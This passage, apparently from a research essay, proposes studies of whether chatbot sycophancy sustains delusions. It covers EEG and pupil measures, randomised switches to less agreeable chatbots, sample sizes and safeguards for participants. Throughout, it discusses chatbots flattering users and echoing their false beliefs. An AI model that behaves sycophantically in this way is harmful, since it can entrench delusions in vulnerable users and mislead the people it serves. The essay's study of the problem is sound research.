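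*Associations Between Blunted Pupillary Constriction and Dilation in Individuals with Schizophrenia* concerns evidence that the pupils of people with schizophrenia both narrow and widen less than other people's. A small response therefore needn't mean that a patient was less surprised. Researchers would have to compare each person's pupil responses to expected and unexpected replies, and also measure their response to light. Playing the replies aloud would keep screen brightness constant.

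The mismatch negativity is the best-known electrical measure of surprise. A person hears a series of identical tones and then a different one, and electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) record the brain's extra response to the odd tone. *Neurophysiology in psychosis* cites a meta-analysis of 104 studies in which this response was much smaller in people with schizophrenia than in healthy people (g = −0.95). The reduction was about half as large in first-episode patients as in people with chronic schizophrenia (−0.42 versus −0.81).

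The reduced response doesn't seem to track the symptoms that the theory is meant to explain, which weakens these figures as evidence for a fault in prediction errors. Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, discuss a study of 56 people with schizophrenia, 34 people who regularly heard voices but functioned well, and 48 controls. Only the people with schizophrenia had a reduced response, although the voice hearers' hallucinations were about as severe as theirs. Within each of these two groups, the size of the response was unrelated to the severity of symptoms. Antipsychotics that block dopamine D2 receptors also do little to restore the response, even though they treat delusions.

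Mancini and Nour point out that tones involve an early stage of hearing, while a delusion is an abstract belief about the world. An EEG recorded as a participant hears a chatbot's verdict would be more relevant to delusions. Mancini and Nour also warn against endlessly adjusting the theory to fit awkward results, so researchers should say beforehand which signal they expect to change. Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026), in *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, add that no single biological measure captures precision directly. If researchers infer precision only from a patient's symptoms, they can't then use it to explain those symptoms.

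### Switching people to a less sycophantic chatbot

To test whether agreement sustains a belief for months, researchers could recruit heavy chatbot users who are not currently psychotic and randomly switch half of them to a version that agrees less. Every week, all participants would rate how sure they were of the same few personal beliefs and report their sleep, mood and chatbot use. They would occasionally see independent evidence about one of those beliefs. The chatbots should remember earlier sessions, unlike those in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

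Under the prediction-error hypothesis, people who switch to a less sycophantic version of a chatbot should become less certain of false beliefs and more responsive to evidence, even if they use the chatbot for just as long. If the new version clearly disagreed more but neither certainty nor responsiveness changed, that would count against the hypothesis. If certainty fell only in people who lost interest and used the chatbot less, the result would fit the reward explanation better.

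A second random assignment could test the role of sleep by blocking half of each group from using the chatbot between midnight and six in the morning. If the restriction helped people equally with either version, lost sleep would probably matter more than the chatbot's agreement. The weekly ratings would also show whether a person's conviction was already rising before their use became heavy.

Participants might undermine the experiment by using another company's chatbot, so researchers would have to ask whether they had. Keeping people in the study would be harder still. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 16% of those assigned a chatbot did not complete every session. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions, and only 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. In a trial of delusions, researchers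 would have to find out whether someone who stopped replying had lost interest or was in hospital. They would need permission in advance to contact a relative or check medical records.

### The sample that a rare outcome requires

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the group using the ordinary chatbot in a trial had the same rate, and the less sycophantic chatbot halved it, the trial would need about 67,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 37% stayed to the end, it would have to recruit roughly 360,000 people in total. New delusions are probably rarer still, and an outcome ten times rarer needs about ten times as many participants.

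Recruiting people at high risk of psychosis would make the sample size manageable. *Atypical prediction error learning is associated with prodromal symptoms* gives estimates that 15% of people whom clinicians identify as high-risk develop a psychotic disorder within a year, and 25% within three years. A study would need only about 275 people per group to detect a fall from 15% to 7.5%. But such a large benefit is unlikely, because most of those who became ill would do so for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% would take about 2,000 people per group.

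Starting with conviction would be more practical, because every participant can report it. About 390 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A trial of that size could test the proposed mechanism, though it would provide little evidence about how often chatbots cause delusions.

### Protecting participants

It would be wrong to give someone prone to psychosis an unusually sycophantic chatbot to see whether they become deluded. In a trial with vulnerable people, the comparison group should use an ordinary chatbot and the other group a more critical one, so that nobody faces more sycophancy than they would outside the study. Experiments that need extreme sycophancy can use beliefs about neutral topics, such as the strength of a paper bridge, and researchers should correct any false beliefs before participants leave.

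Neutral beliefs are safer to test but less like delusions. If a chatbot's echoes had no effect on someone's opinion of a paper bridge, they might still affect a belief that the person lies awake thinking about. A positive result would show that the mechanism exists, but not that it causes illness.

A longer trial would need stopping rules. For instance, a clinician outside the research team could call any participant who sleeps less than four hours two nights in a row, becomes sharply more convinced of a threatening belief, or mentions harming themselves or someone else. The clinician could then end that person's participation and arrange care. An independent committee should be able to stop the whole trial if one group is clearly doing worse. The participants the clinician removes may be the ones developing a delusion, so the analysis should count each removal as a bad outcome, not as missing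 data.

Consent is another difficulty, because participants who hear that the chatbot may flatter them will be more on guard than ordinary users. The advice-taking game involves no lying, because researchers tell players that the adviser may help or mislead them. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that this warning still makes some people wary in their first session, and suggest comparing the second and third sessions instead. Chatbot studies could make the same comparison.

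### Running studies and companies' data

Some of these predictions could be tested by adding to psychosis research that is already planned. King's College London's *Belief-updating, Speech and Psychosis (BASIS)* is a registered observational study of whether belief updating and speech can predict relapse. According to its registry entry, about 84% of patients relapse at least once within three years of a first episode, so even a modest sample would include many relapses. The study is listed there as not yet enrolling. Its planned end date is 6 January 2027, according to what appears to be its recruitment page, South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Using belief-updating and speech to predict psychosis relapse*. BASIS isn't about chatbots, but a similar study could ask patients every week how they use them.

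Psychiatrists also hope to learn from patients' own chat logs, López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. But donated logs have gaps. For nine of the 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the researchers couldn't tell which model had written the replies. Augustin and colleagues note that nobody outside the AI companies knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without harm, so researchers can't calculate how often delusions occur.

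Chatbot companies have much of the information needed to test these predictions, and they may be the only ones able to run a large enough trial. When a company introduces a less sycophantic model, it could switch users to it in random order over the first few weeks. Outside researchers could publish their analysis plan in advance and send their code to the company, which would return only totals for each group. The totals could show whether users who switched early expressed fewer delusional ideas than those still waiting. To find out whether fewer of them became ill, the researchers would need consent from some users to link their accounts to their medical records.
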